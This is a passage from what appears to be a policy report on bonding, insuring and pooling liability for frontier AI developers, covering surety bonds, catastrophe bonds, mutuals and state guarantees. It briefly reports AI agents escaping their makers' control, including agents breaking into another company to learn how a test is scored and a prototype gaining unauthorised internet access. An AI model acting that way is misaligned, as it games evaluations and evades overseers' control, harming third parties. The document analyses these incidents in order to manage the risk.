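A well's owner knows when drilling it that somebody will have to plug it, and roughly what that will cost, so the bond is fairly easy to size and to claim on. The closest equivalent for an AI developer may be the cost of investigating an incident and telling the victims about it. For OpenAI that probably meant millions of dollars' worth of computing, a sum any surety could guarantee. The harm to other people is much less predictable, and in that respect AI is more like reactors and rockets.

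Sureties in Texas could also draw on the records of thousands of producers with similar wells. There are few frontier AI developers, and most of their recorded incidents did limited harm and involved models they have since replaced. The nuclear industry's scheme began without a loss record, but only because the government took on most of the risk. Several proposals for AI borrow from nuclear law for this reason.

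A well or a reactor stays in one place, where an insurer can inspect it and neighbours know whom to blame. A rocket moves, but it takes off from a known site, and safety officers can usually destroy it if it goes off course. Hugging Face, by contrast, could not tell where OpenAI's agents had come from. Even a physical hazard can remain dangerous after it is switched off. The reactors running at Fukushima shut down automatically when the earthquake struck, but they still needed cooling, and three melted down because the tsunami had disabled it.

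Physical hazards also have limits that an engineer can calculate. A rocket carries a known amount of fuel, and a reactor contains a known amount of radioactive material. In the most extreme case cited by Taxpayers for Common Sense, cleaning up a well cost $603,000. But the harm from an AI model depends on what its copies do and which systems they can reach.

Weil gives the example of an AI system whose release carries a one-in-a-million chance of causing $1 trillion in harm. If the bond were sized by the FAA's formula for launches, it would have to cover the full $1 trillion, because that chance is ten times the smallest one the FAA counts. Nobody sells that much cover. The ceiling in the launch law would then reduce the requirement to $500 million, or one two-thousandth of the harm.

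## How would a frontier developer be bonded, and who would take the risk?

No legislature seems to have required a developer to post a bond before training or releasing a frontier model, so the terms of such a bond are still undecided. Legislators could borrow some terms from the rules for wells and rockets, but others would have to be new because an AI model can do harm before anyone outside the company knows it exists.

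### The terms of a bond

To cover a model like OpenAI's unreleased prototype, the developer would have to post the bond before training, or at the latest before giving the model access to tools and a network. Because a model can't be tested before it exists, a regulator could set a provisional amount based on the computing power the developer planned to use, then revise it after testing. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) proposes that insurers similarly base premiums on a model's training compute, its capability and safety evaluations, and how widely the developer deploys it.

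A court judgment or a measurable event could trigger payment, and AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) sets out the trade-off. A court award is accurate, but victims may wait years for it. A measurable event, such as an AI system independently gaining access to more than a set amount of resources, allows quick payment, but somebody has to guess in advance which events go with real harm. One compromise is for the event to move the money into escrow until a court decides who should receive it.

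Another drawback of a recorded event is that often only the developer can see it. If OpenAI could have lost part of its bond over the internet access that one of its teams noticed in May, the team would have had a reason not to report it. The bond should therefore penalise a failure to report more heavily than the event itself.

A state agency could hold the bond for outside victims, but the developer's contracts might limit what its customers could collect. According to Allen, OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to a customer to the fees that customer paid over the previous 12 months. A surety can normally use the developer's defences, so a business that had paid $20,000 in fees and lost $1 million might collect only $20,000 from the bond. For the bond to pay for break-ins, legislators would have to override such terms and allow claims for purely financial loss. They would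 also need a rule for dividing the money, or the quickest claimants could exhaust the bond before others discovered that someone had copied their files.

The bond also needs a rule for when the developer gets its money back. Texas can release a driller's bond once the well is plugged. The nearest equivalent for a model is deleting every copy. A developer could perhaps prove it had done this if the model never left its own computers, but it could never prove it for an open-weight model. A bond on an open-weight model would need a fixed term, after which the public would carry the risk.

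Insurers face the same choice. An occurrence policy covers anything that happens while it is in force, even if the victim claims decades later, as many asbestos victims did. A claims-made policy covers only claims made before it expires. Insurers would probably prefer claims-made policies for AI, but these would be useless to a victim whose stolen data surfaced after the developer had gone out of business.

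### Auditors instead of bonds

Few people have proposed a bond in the strict sense for frontier developers. AI Frontiers suggests that regulators could require a different instrument, the catastrophe bond, as a condition of a licence. The main American bills of 2026 rely on auditors. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July, would make the largest developers retain licensed "independent verification organizations" to audit how they manage risk. Connecticut will license up to five such organisations in a pilot from July 2027, and their approval will count as evidence in court. A California bill that would have shielded approved developers from lawsuits failed.

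Weil objects that under these plans developers would typically choose and pay their own auditors. Banks chose and paid the credit-rating agencies in the same way before the 2008 financial crisis, and the agencies competed to be lenient. He wants developers to carry compulsory liability insurance instead, so that whoever judges a model safe loses money if it isn't. He points out that Underwriters Laboratories, whose safety mark appears on billions of products, began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who had to pay when buildings burned.

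Allen replies that the state would license the auditors, that the Connecticut and Ohio plans bar their staff from holding shares in the companies they check, and that insurers could use their reports. Fathom, the non-profit that developed the auditor model, paid for his paper. These are sensible safeguards, but a licence doesn't put the auditor's own money at risk. Texas drillers became more careful after a surety stood to lose money on them, and none of these bills would give a developer a guarantor with money at stake.

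### A $20 billion bond

Suppose a law requires a developer to provide $20 billion of security. The developer has $50 billion that creditors could reach, and it is strictly liable for any harm its models cause. Each year, the models have a 1% chance of causing $5 billion of harm and a 0.1% chance of causing $200 billion. The developer could deposit its own money, buy a surety bond under which it must reimburse the surety, or buy insurance that covers the first $20 billion of any loss.

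| | Own deposit | Surety bond | Insurance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer's loss if the harm is $5bn | $5bn | $5bn, after reimbursing the surety | Nothing |
| Developer's loss if the harm is $200bn | $50bn | $50bn | $50bn |
| What victims of the $200bn harm receive | $50bn | $70bn | $70bn |
| Guarantor's average loss per year | None | $20m | $70m |
| Developer's yearly saving if it halves both risks and the premium stays the same | $50m | $50m | $25m |
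| The same, if the premium falls with the risk | No premium | $60m | $60m |

Under all three arrangements, the victims of the smaller harm are paid in full. After the larger harm, the deposit adds nothing to the developer's $50 billion, but it ensures that $20 billion of it is still there. A surety or an insurer adds another $20 billion, which raises the share of their losses that victims recover from 25% to 35%.

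The incentives differ mainly for the smaller harm. Insurance removes the developer's direct reason to prevent it, unless the premium depends on the developer's precautions or the policy has a large deductible. Under the surety bond, the developer still bears the loss, so the bond works better when the guarantor cannot see what the developer is doing. But halving both risks would reduce expected harm by $125 million a year, and none of the arrangements gives the developer even half of that benefit, because most of the harm comes from the larger disaster, which neither the developer nor its guarantor can pay for.

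All three would also be expensive. If the developer could earn 10% on its money elsewhere and the deposit paid 4%, locking up $20 billion would cost $1.2 billion a year. Insurers told Trout that they might charge 6–10% of the policy limit for a few hundred million dollars of catastrophic AI cover. At 10%, a $20 billion policy would cost $2 billion a year, nearly 30 times the expected claims in this example. A surety should charge less because it expects reimbursement. But it might also demand collateral, and if the collateral had to cover the whole bond, the developer would tie up as much money as with a deposit and pay the surety's fee as well.

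A deposit can also be accepted without any outsider checking on the developer. It would provide money but not the scrutiny that seems to have produced most of the benefit in Texas. It would probably be most useful to have the developer bear the first few billion dollars of losses and an outside guarantor take the next layer.

### Limited, strict and exclusive liability

The most developed plan for compulsory insurance comes from Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*. It applies only to what he calls Critical AI Occurrences, events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. A statute might define these by the amount of damage, the type of technical failure, the kind of threat (such as a biological weapon) or the target (such as a power grid). For these events the developer's liability would have three features:

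- Strict: the developer could still argue that victims had wrongfully caused the event or had failed to limit their own losses, but not that it had been careful.
- Exclusive: victims could claim only against the developer, so insurers would not have to set aside money for the same disaster under the policies of every business that used the model.
- Limited: the developer would owe nothing above a cap.

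The cap seems odd in a plan to make developers more careful. Trout argues that bankruptcy already limits what a developer can lose, so a cap set well above its assets, with insurance behind it, would leave victims better off than they are now. Without a cap, premiums would be prohibitive. He also thinks that a cap much higher than $200 billion would only reduce developers' activity, not make them take more care. Whether he is right depends on how much safety extra spending can buy. In the earlier example of a $1 trillion disaster, a developer with $200 billion at stake spent nothing on care, while one with the full trillion at stake spent $3.2 billion. Those figures were illustrative, but Trout offers no measurements for his claim either.

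But under exclusive liability, a deployer that carelessly gave an agent control of a water system would owe the victims nothing, even though it might have been the easiest party to stop. It would be better to let the developer's insurer recover part of the payout from such a deployer.

A judgment-proof developer has little reason to buy insurance voluntarily, and Trout gives further reasons for making it compulsory. The developers that push ahead fastest are likely to be those that most underestimate the danger, a version of the winner's curse. Compulsory insurance would make them pay now for a risk they underestimate. It would also keep safer developers in the market. If only the riskiest bought cover, premiums would rise until even they gave it up. Trout also expects insurers to behave like regulators, by inspecting developers, funding safety research and lobbying for stricter rules.

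### When insurers reduce risk

By December 2025 Trout was more cautious about that last prediction. Insurance makes people less careful because someone else will pay, an effect called moral hazard. Insurance therefore reduces harm overall only if insurers prevent more harm than moral hazard causes. Trout reviewed research on many kinds of insurance to find out when that happens.

Industry insiders say that policies above about $100 million get a disproportionate amount of the insurer's attention, while small customers get a standard form. Research on pollution fits this pattern. Insurance against frequent small releases sometimes made firms dirtier, but insurance against catastrophic ones, such as oil spills and leaks from waste storage tanks, seems to have made them safer. Specialist insurers also do better than general ones. The company that insures American reactors against claims by the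 public employs nuclear engineers, inspects the plants and adjusts premiums based on what it finds.

Insurers can also reduce claims without reducing harm. Some cyber insurers hire lawyers who help customers keep damaging information out of court. An insurer might likewise advise a developer's staff to write fewer internal warnings, although strict liability would mostly remove this temptation. Competition may discourage insurers from paying for safety research, because a rival could use the results to offer the same customers a lower price.

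Trout concludes that the details of the law would largely decide whether compulsory AI insurance did any good. He contrasts two versions:

| | Mostly collects premiums | More likely to reduce risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who must buy it | Many developers and deployers | A few developers at the frontier |
| What it covers | Many kinds of harm, mostly small | Named catastrophes, with no exclusions for things like infrastructure failure |
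| Minimum cover | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Who may sell it | Almost any insurer, including one the developer owns | Only insurers with strong credit ratings that the developer does not own |

Under the first version, several insurers would compete for customers, do little research and learn what to charge from losses as they occurred. The largest developers would insure themselves through captives, subsidiaries that insure only their parent companies. Captives would have the same weakness as the coal companies' self-bonds.

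The practical problem with the second version is that Trout expects insurers to refuse once the required cover goes much past $500 million, so legislators would have to push developers or insurers into forming a joint company to sell it. Trout's employer sells AI insurance, though it did not fund the research. His argument is harder to dismiss as a sales pitch because his employer might not win the monopoly that his preferred law would create. The evidence is the weakest part of the argument, since much of the support for a specialised monopoly comes from the nuclear industry.

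The record of cyber insurance is less encouraging. Allen cites research by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who found that cyber insurers competed on price, asked shallow questions about security and routinely reimbursed ransoms, which may have helped finance the criminals. Trout answers that even a crude premium based on the size of a developer's operations would discourage it from expanding too fast. That seems right, but such a premium would not reward a developer for building a better sandbox.

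### Selling the risk to investors

Investors have more money than insurers, and some already take on disaster risk by buying catastrophe bonds, which work more like insurance than like surety bonds. For example, an insurer worried about a Florida hurricane sells a bond to investors, and a separate company holds their money in safe assets. The insurer pays the investors a high rate of interest. If a hurricane of the specified kind strikes, the separate company releases the money to cover the losses. Otherwise the investors get it back when the bond ends. Because the money is set aside from the start, the payout doesn't depend on a guarantor staying solvent.

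AI Frontiers proposes that AI developers sell similar bonds, mainly to hedge funds and to funds that specialise in insurance risks. It assumes that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money in an average year. They would want that 2% back, plus four to six times that amount for taking on a poorly understood risk, so the developer would pay 10–14% of the sum invested each year. If five large developers each spent $10 million a year, together they could support $350 million to $500 million of cover. According to the article, this could grow to $3 billion to $5 billion within years. Even $500 million would pay for only 0.25% of a $200 billion disaster.

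The price of the bonds might be more useful than the money they provide. Each developer would pay a surcharge based on an independent index of its safety practices, so careless developers would pay more. Anyone could watch the price for signs that investors were becoming worried. AI Frontiers argues that if nobody bought the bonds at a plausible price, that would suggest the danger was greater than developers or regulators had assumed.

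Such a signal would be hard to interpret. If a developer's rate rises from 12% to 14%, investors may think the expected loss has gone up from 2% to about 2.3%, or they may want a bigger reward for bearing the same danger. An AI disaster would probably also bring down the price of AI shares, so investors who already own those shares would want extra compensation for holding the bonds, or would not buy them. Some might buy the bonds and bet against technology shares. A lack of buyers could therefore just mean that most funds already had enough money in AI.

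Investors also have no reason to care how bad a disaster would be once it is large enough to wipe out their money. A $500 million bond would have the same price whether the most likely disaster would cost $1 billion or $1 trillion. Investors would also have little evidence on which to base that price. AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* notes that insurance and bond markets rely on records of similar past events, which are scarce for AI.

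A variant called the AI risk bond would let each developer write its own trigger, which independent auditors would then rate. If the trigger fired, the investors' money would go directly from escrow to the victims. Supporters expect investors to demand a higher return when a trigger is badly written, and investors probably would if it were vague. But a trigger so narrow that it hardly ever fires benefits both the investors, who are less likely to lose their money, and the developer, which pays less interest. Only the victims lose, and they have no say in the sale. If the purpose is to compensate them, a regulator should write the trigger.

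### What developers can buy in 2026

Many insurers are preparing to exclude AI risk. Allen, writing in September 2026 for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reports that more than 60 American property and casualty insurers have filed for permission to exclude AI losses. State regulators have approved over 80% of such requests. One insurer's exclusion applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a business could lose its cover merely because somebody accused it of using AI. Insurers that file for an exclusion don't always use it. AIG obtained the option but says it has no current plans to exercise it.

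Older policies often don't mention AI. According to Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, a group led by the AI insurer AIUC, with co-authors from Anthropic and OpenAI, found that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents lies in this "silent" cover, which insurers have mostly not charged for. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* adds that some people in the industry consider the warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new products. That suspicion is reasonable because AIUC sells such products, but the figure could still be right.

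The new insurance products are small compared with a $20 billion bond. Armilla covers up to $25 million per customer, and AIUC covers up to $50 million if the customer passes quarterly tests against AIUC's own safety standard. OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million of cover in 2025, or 1.5% of such a bond. Allen says OpenAI and Anthropic have both looked into captive insurers.

After the summer's break-ins, insurers had to decide whether their existing policies covered such events. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reports that cyber insurers were reviewing their wording because an agent can now attack a company without direct human instruction. Allen notes that a policy that defines a "user" as an employee or contractor may not cover what a rogue agent does.

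In October the Financial Times reported that insurers were preparing for claims worth millions of dollars over AI agents that had escaped their makers' control. A Chinese summary, 金融界's *英媒称保险公司正准备应对因AI代理“失控”而引发的数百万美元索赔* (2026), says the industry was increasingly worried that executives such as Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic might be held responsible for what their models did. If someone sued them, the companies' directors' and officers' insurers could have to pay, because this insurance covers claims against executives over how they run a company. These insurers may therefore already be guarantors for AI agents without having chosen to be.

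Allen recommends that the federal government support the market with a shared database of AI incidents, a review of the exclusions before they become standard, licensed auditors and, eventually, public money to back the largest losses. The database is the easiest to support, since even the harshest critics of cyber insurance want one. But it would mostly record ordinary failures, such as a chatbot inventing a refund policy. Records of a thousand such failures would help an insurer price the next one but be little help in estimating the chance of a $200 billion disaster.

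### Can anyone price it?

Insurers have often covered risks with no history of losses. Weil points out that they insured satellites before there were records of satellite failures, and reactors before any had melted down. They don't need to know the exact odds, only what price they would accept to take the risk, and they can charge more when a developer is secretive. This argument holds up well for losses that an insurer could pay. The insurer will sometimes get the price wrong, but losing money gives it a strong reason to improve.

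Trout found that insurers do fairly well with known dangers they cannot measure precisely, such as reactor accidents, but badly with dangers they have not imagined. Before the attacks of September 2001 they hardly thought about terrorism on that scale, and afterwards affordable cover disappeared. Until July 2026, insurers probably had not imagined an agent breaking into another company to find out how a test is scored. That danger is now known, though still hard to measure precisely, but each new generation of models may do something else that nobody had thought of.

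Correlated failures are a harder problem because better data would not solve it. Suppose 1,000 businesses each buy $10 million of cover, and each has a 1% chance of a total loss in a given year. The insurer expects ten claims, or $100 million. If the businesses fail independently, the chance of more than 20 claims is below 1 in 500, so $200 million will almost always cover the claims. Now suppose they all run the same model, and it either works for everyone or fails for everyone. The average is still $100 million a year, but there is a 1% chance of paying $10 billion, so the insurer needs 50 times as much capital. If investors want an 8% annual return on that capital, it costs the insurer $800 million a year, eight times the expected claims.

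Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* reports that an executive at the insurance broker Aon said the industry could absorb a single $400 million loss but not 10,000 claims arising from one AI provider's mistake. A developer's guarantor might have to pay out on the bond in the same week that it received claims from thousands of the developer's customers.

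Even a guarantor that knew the odds exactly would have no reason to charge for losses beyond its limit. In the $20 billion example, the premium would be the same if the rarer disaster cost $20 billion instead of $200 billion. Weil accepts that for extreme catastrophes an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor. He hopes that precautions that prevent ordinary losses, such as stronger containment and closer monitoring of agents, will also make catastrophes less likely. They may help prevent accidents like the Hugging Face attack, but they might do less against a model that gave no warning.

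For now, private guarantors could probably take on a few hundred million dollars of a developer's risk, at a high price. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report by AIUC and its co-authors, argues that billions of dollars of cover is achievable by 2030 if the industry coordinates, but it treats catastrophes such as loss of control as a separate problem. Trout proposes that the state insure the risks that private companies cannot.

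## Could rival companies or the state stand behind a developer?

If private insurers will cover a frontier developer for only a few hundred million dollars, the rest has to come from someone richer. The developer's rivals understand the technology better than any insurer, and some of them are very rich. The state can raise money by taxing and borrowing.

### Making rivals pay the rest

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that frontier developers pay for one another's catastrophes. Friedman modelled the plan on state insurance guaranty associations, which American insurers generally have to join. When a member fails, the association pays that insurer's policyholders, usually up to a limit, and collects the money from the surviving members.

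The AI version would work like this:

1. A court holds a developer liable for a catastrophe.
2. The developer pays until it has nothing left, and so does any insurer it has.
3. A formula estimates how risky each of the other frontier developers is, from figures such as its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI.
4. Those developers pay the remaining damages in proportion to their riskiness.

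Friedman accepts that the plan would achieve little if courts rarely held developers liable. Hugging Face, for example, would have had trouble establishing a claim against OpenAI. Legislators would therefore also have to change the liability rules, perhaps by adopting a model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) that declares training and releasing frontier models abnormally dangerous.

Victims would have more money to claim on, but Friedman also wants to change how developers behave. He thinks they race each other because any company that slows down to work on safety falls behind. They also have little reason to pay for tools that detect dangerous behaviour in models, since rivals can copy such tools. If each developer might have to pay for the others' disasters, it would have a reason to give its tools away, agree on common precautions and check that the others kept to them.

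### A $500 billion loss

Suppose a developer's model causes $500 billion of damage. The developer pays $100 billion, which is all it has, and four rivals owe the other $400 billion. In the table, each rival could normally pay a quarter more than it owes. The last column assumes the catastrophe has halved what each can pay.

| Rival | Share | Owes ($bn) | Could normally pay ($bn) | Could pay after the catastrophe ($bn) |
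| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 40% | 160 | 200 | 100 |
| B | 30% | 120 | 150 | 75 |
| C | 20% | 80 | 100 | 50 |
| D | 10% | 40 | 50 | 25 |
| Total | 100% | 400 | 500 | 250 |

If the rivals are unharmed, the victims recover everything they lost. Without the plan they would get 20 cents on the dollar.

Giants such as Alphabet and Microsoft might be able to pay, but much of their wealth is in assets such as data centres, which would be hard to sell quickly after an AI disaster. A start-up that loses money every quarter could not pay anything like these sums, and Friedman's formula takes no account of wealth. If Rival A were a start-up with only $20 billion, it would fall $140 billion short. The law could leave the victims to bear the shortfall, in which case they would recover 72 cents on the dollar, or charge it to the other three, whose bills would rise by 58%.

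The same event could easily hurt all the rivals, because their models might have the same flaw and frightened customers might stop using AI altogether. Borrowing would also be difficult, because investors would be losing money at the same time. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, the leading AI companies account for about three-quarters of the returns on the S&P 500 share index since ChatGPT's launch. If the rivals could raise only $250 billion, the victims would get 70 cents on the dollar and all five developers would be bankrupt.

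Guaranty associations avoid ruining their members by limiting what they charge each year, typically to about 2% of an insurer's premiums. Such a low limit is enough because the associations have many members and most failures are small. If four AI developers had combined revenue of $200 billion and paid 2% of it each year, they would need a century to pay $400 billion.

An earlier proposal would have had companies pay in advance. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around*, first written in 2019, suggested "AI guarantee schemes" modelled on the funds that protect bank depositors. They would mainly compensate people for harm that nobody could have foreseen, and for which a court would therefore hold nobody liable. Anyone who accepted an award would give up the right to sue. The paper preferred advance payment partly because charging companies after a crisis hits them when they are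 already in difficulty, though it considered a crisis large enough to empty the funds a remote possibility in AI. Such a scheme might have helped Hugging Face more than Friedman's plan would have, because it does not need a liable developer. But saving $400 billion at 2% of revenue would also take a century.

### Would rivals police each other?

Suppose the $500 billion disaster has a 0.1% chance of happening each year, and an inspection programme would halve that chance. The programme would be worth $200 million a year to the four rivals together, but only $80 million to Rival A, which has the largest share. If it cost $100 million a year, no rival would pay for it alone.

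Friedman expects developers to solve this by forming a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, as many large American law firms have done. Shipowners have used mutuals for about 170 years, and these now cover more than 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage. Trout, Kvist and Dattani (2026) propose one for frontier developers in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*. It would enforce standards, review incidents and pool safety research. Unlike Friedman's plan, a mutual normally collects premiums before anything has gone wrong.

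The nuclear industry offers some evidence that timing matters. American reactor operators have had to share the cost of each other's accidents since 1975, but Trout points out that they began policing one another effectively only after Three Mile Island in 1979. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations now inspects their plants. Operators must belong to it to buy cover from the industry's mutual insurer, which uses the inspections to set premiums. The institute once got two top executives at a plant's owner fired by leaking damaging information to the government regulator. Peer pressure evidently can work, but here it took an accident to start it, and the regulator could revoke a licence if peer pressure failed.

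Shared interests can also encourage secrecy. After Three Mile Island, the plant's owner sued the manufacturer, and embarrassing facts about both companies began to emerge. Other operators pressed them to settle, and they did. AI developers who had to pay for each other's disasters would have a similar reason to keep each other's mistakes out of court. The law should therefore require them to report incidents to a regulator as well as to the mutual.

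### Friedman's answers to the objections

The usual objection to sharing losses is moral hazard. Friedman's main answer is that the developer would lose everything before its rivals paid anything. In the example, the developer has $100 billion at stake with or without the plan.

But he worries that bankruptcy could interrupt valuable safety work or leave a developer's staff and technology with a less scrupulous owner. He therefore considers having rivals pay earlier, perhaps once damages passed a fixed amount, and treating their contributions as loans. This would bring back some of the moral hazard. If rivals took over payment after the first $50 billion and were never repaid, the developer would have only half as much to lose. Friedman replies that rivals who expect recklessness will watch more closely, which is plausible only if they can see what happens inside one another's laboratories.

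Riskiness is harder to measure. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures American bank deposits, uses a similar formula to charge banks, but it can also draw on regular inspections and the records of thousands of failed banks. The formula for AI developers would rely on computing power, model size and revenue, which mostly measure a developer's size, so it would not reward better precautions. Revenue would also have been a poor guide to the danger of OpenAI's unreleased prototype.

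Safety agreements between competitors might break antitrust law. Friedman thinks courts would probably allow genuine ones, because they usually weigh an agreement's benefits against the harm to competition, and he suggests a statutory exemption to remove any doubt. The exemption would have to be narrow, because established developers could otherwise set standards that kept newcomers out, or agree to delay new models so that they could keep charging high prices for old ones. Safety may sometimes require delay, so a regulator would have to approve each agreement to delay individually.

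Foreign developers are a gap in the plan. Friedman, in *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, lists membership among the design questions a law would have to settle. If foreign companies stayed outside, American developers would bear a cost that their competitors avoided, and victims of a foreign model could not claim on the pool. Congress could make membership a condition of selling AI services in the United States. This condition would not cover a developer that published an open-weight model abroad and sold nothing. American companies would also reasonably object to guaranteeing a rival they could not inspect.

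### A compulsory fee

Trout proposes an AI Disaster Insurance Program, in which the state would cover the risks that private insurers will not. Anyone training a model with more than a certain amount of computing power would have to join and pay a fee for each training run. A government agency would estimate the cost of various disasters, and experts, probably surveyed once a year, would estimate how likely each one is. A 1-in-10,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster, for example, would add $100 million to the fee.

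The experts would include the developers themselves, who know the most but would like the fee to be low. Trout's remedy is the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that the researcher Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each expert answers a question and also predicts how the others will answer it. The main part of the score is:

score = ln(share of experts who gave that answer ÷ average predicted share)

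Suppose experts are asked whether a planned model has more than a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a certain disaster. If 40% say yes but the average prediction was 25%, everyone who said yes scores ln(40/25), or 0.47, and everyone who said no scores ln(60/75), or –0.22. Prelec uses the geometric mean for the average, and another part of the score rewards accurate predictions. The experts are paid according to their scores.

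The method rewards honesty because people reasonably treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. An expert who has seen alarming test results will suppose that some colleagues have seen similar ones. She will therefore expect "yes" to be more common than the group as a whole predicts, so "yes" is the answer most likely to earn her money. An expert who has seen only reassuring results has the same kind of reason to say "no". This works only if each expert believes that enough of the others are answering honestly.

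A developer might still lie if a lower fee were worth more to it than a good score. Trout would raise the payments for good scores, make sure most respondents were independent, fine developers for colluding and reward people who reported them. He also suggests ignoring a developer's answers when setting that developer's fee. But its answers would then affect only its rivals' fees, giving it a reason to exaggerate the danger.

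The scores do not depend on whether an answer is true. This lets the survey cover disasters that have never happened, but it also means experts who honestly share a mistake will not lose money for it. Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing.

### How the fee prevents harm

In the earlier example of a model that could cause $1 trillion of harm, a developer with $200 billion at stake spent nothing on care. If the state charged it a fee equal to the expected harm remaining after its precautions, the developer would spend the ideal $3.2 billion on care and pay a $2 billion fee, because spending less on care would raise the fee by more than it saved.

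By itself, the state's promise to pay the victims would make the developer less careful, because the state would take over even the $200 billion that the developer could have paid. The fee works because the developer pays it before any harm occurs, while it still has money. The fee could therefore discourage a developer even from risking human extinction.

But the fee has to fall when the developer takes more care. Trout criticises the government's nuclear indemnity fees because they depended on a reactor's maximum power, which gave operators no reason to be careful in any other respect. Yet he recommends basing his own fee on the computing power used in training, adjusted for the efficiency of the software. If two developers used the same computing power and paid the same fee, the more careful one would gain nothing, and in the example both would spend nothing on care. The fee could still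 lead them to train a smaller model, or none. To reward precautions, the survey would probably have to cover each developer separately, but outside experts know much less about one company's safeguards than about AI in general.

Errors in the experts' estimates also affect how much the developer spends on care. In the example, it would spend $3.2 billion if they estimated the risk correctly, $1.8 billion if they put the risk at half its true level, and nothing if they put it at a tenth.

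Trout would use some of the fees for safety research, distributed through quadratic financing. Developers choose which projects to support, and the government tops up their contributions. A project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of the individual contributions:

total = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

If four developers each give a project $1 million, it receives $16 million, of which the government pays $12 million. If one developer gives $4 million alone, the government adds nothing. The formula favours research that several developers find useful but that each would otherwise leave the others to fund. A developer could cheat by disguising its $4 million as four separate gifts to collect the extra $12 million. The government could probably detect this when there are only a few developers, but a small group would also find it easier to collude.

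Money spent on research would not be available to compensate victims. But covering a single $1 trillion loss would take 500 fees of $2 billion, so the state would have to rely mainly on taxes and borrowing anyway.

### The guarantee that already exists

The US federal government collects more than $5 trillion a year and borrowed trillions during the Covid-19 pandemic, so it could pay for a $1 trillion disaster, though a small country could not. Its main advantage over a company is that it can spread the cost over many years and over people the disaster did not affect.

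The state may end up paying even if it has promised nothing. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that a government cannot credibly rule out rescuing a critical industry or helping disaster victims. Economists call it charity hazard when companies take less care because they expect such help. The help could be a bailout of the developer, cheap loans, government contracts, or emergency services that the developer would otherwise have to pay for.

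Trout thinks charity hazard in AI requires a disaster large enough to force the government to respond and an industry that the government considers too important to lose. He finds the second condition increasingly likely. But his brief look at the *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill suggested that the companies responsible got little help from the government. A public angry about an AI disaster might demand harsh regulation instead of a rescue.

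A financial crash could lead to public help even if no AI system caused harm. Dayen (2026), in *The AI Bailout Could Be Baked Into the AI Bubble*, points out that private lenders own many AI-related assets and their parent companies often own life insurers, which have taken on bad loans. If those insurers failed, state guaranty funds would pay their policyholders. Many states let the surviving insurers deduct some of the cost from their taxes, so taxpayers would contribute without any legislature voting for a bailout. Sherer, in *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, a report for the Open Markets Institute, a campaign group, urges politicians to prepare now to refuse technology companies a bailout. Politicians would find it much harder to refuse people injured by an AI system than to refuse shareholders.

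### Do taxpayers subsidise the risk?

A guarantee can be a subsidy even if the state never pays out. If a disaster costing $1 trillion has a 0.1% chance of happening each year, a free promise to cover it is worth $1 billion a year to whoever would otherwise have to pay.

The American terrorism insurance programme, created after the September 2001 attacks, is open to this criticism. The government promises to pay most of insurers' losses above a certain level and charges nothing in advance. According to AI Frontiers, the Treasury must recover much or all of its money later through surcharges on commercial insurance if total losses stay below a legal threshold. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* calls the programme a straight subsidy and cites evidence that it has created moral hazard. The paper reports that the nuclear scheme, by contrast, has earned the government a modest profit. The nuclear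 fees may still have been too low, because the worst accident has not happened.

Charging in advance is the best answer to the complaint about subsidies. The state can also attach conditions to its guarantee, such as better security and more openness. Stetler (2025), in *Reinsuring AI*, would reserve federal money for the most extreme events, after compulsory private insurance and an industry pool. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) similarly leaves ordinary failures to private insurers and proposes a public or pooled fund for shocks that harm many users at once. With these layers, taxpayers would not pay for routine mistakes, but they would still bear most of a $1 trillion loss.

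The terrorism programme could help set the price. Each year the Treasury describes an imaginary attack and asks insurers what it would cost them. The 2026 scenario combines a plane exploding over data centres in Virginia with a cyberattack on a cloud provider. AI Frontiers proposes a similar exercise for AI disasters. Trout's agency would use the results to better estimate the damage, and his survey of experts to estimate the odds.

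### Harms beyond a state's means

Even a rich state limits what it promises to cover. The terrorism programme covers no more than $100 billion of losses a year, but AI Frontiers mentions a scenario in which an attack on nuclear power plants causes losses of more than $240 billion. Congress could vote to cover more, as it could after a nuclear accident.

Some harms would be too large for even a willing government to compensate in full. If an AI-designed disease killed 1% of Americans, the deaths alone would be a loss of about $34 trillion at $10 million a life, roughly what the American economy produces in a year. The government could pay the families a fixed sum, but not the full value of their loss. If a disaster harmed nearly everyone, the government would have to tax the victims to fund their compensation.

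A disaster could also damage the state's ability to pay. If AI agents disabled banks and power grids for months, tax revenue would collapse when the government most needed it, and lenders might doubt it would recover. The harm could also reach many countries, and no government has promised to compensate foreigners for what its companies' models do.

No state could compensate anyone for human extinction, or for a permanent loss of control over AI that left no working government. Only the fee could help in these cases, but even a one-in-a-million chance of extinction would mean charging $80 billion for a single training run, which very few developers could pay. If a government believed the estimate, it would be simpler to forbid the run.

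## Can anyone answer for an agent that is out of reach?

A state can charge for a training run, or forbid it, only if it knows who is training the model and can make them obey. Once an agent is at large, it may be out of reach in three ways. Copies may be running on machines that its maker does not control, so nobody can stop it. It may be impossible to tell whose it is. Or the person or company responsible may be known but outside the jurisdiction of the victim's courts.

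### What has happened so far

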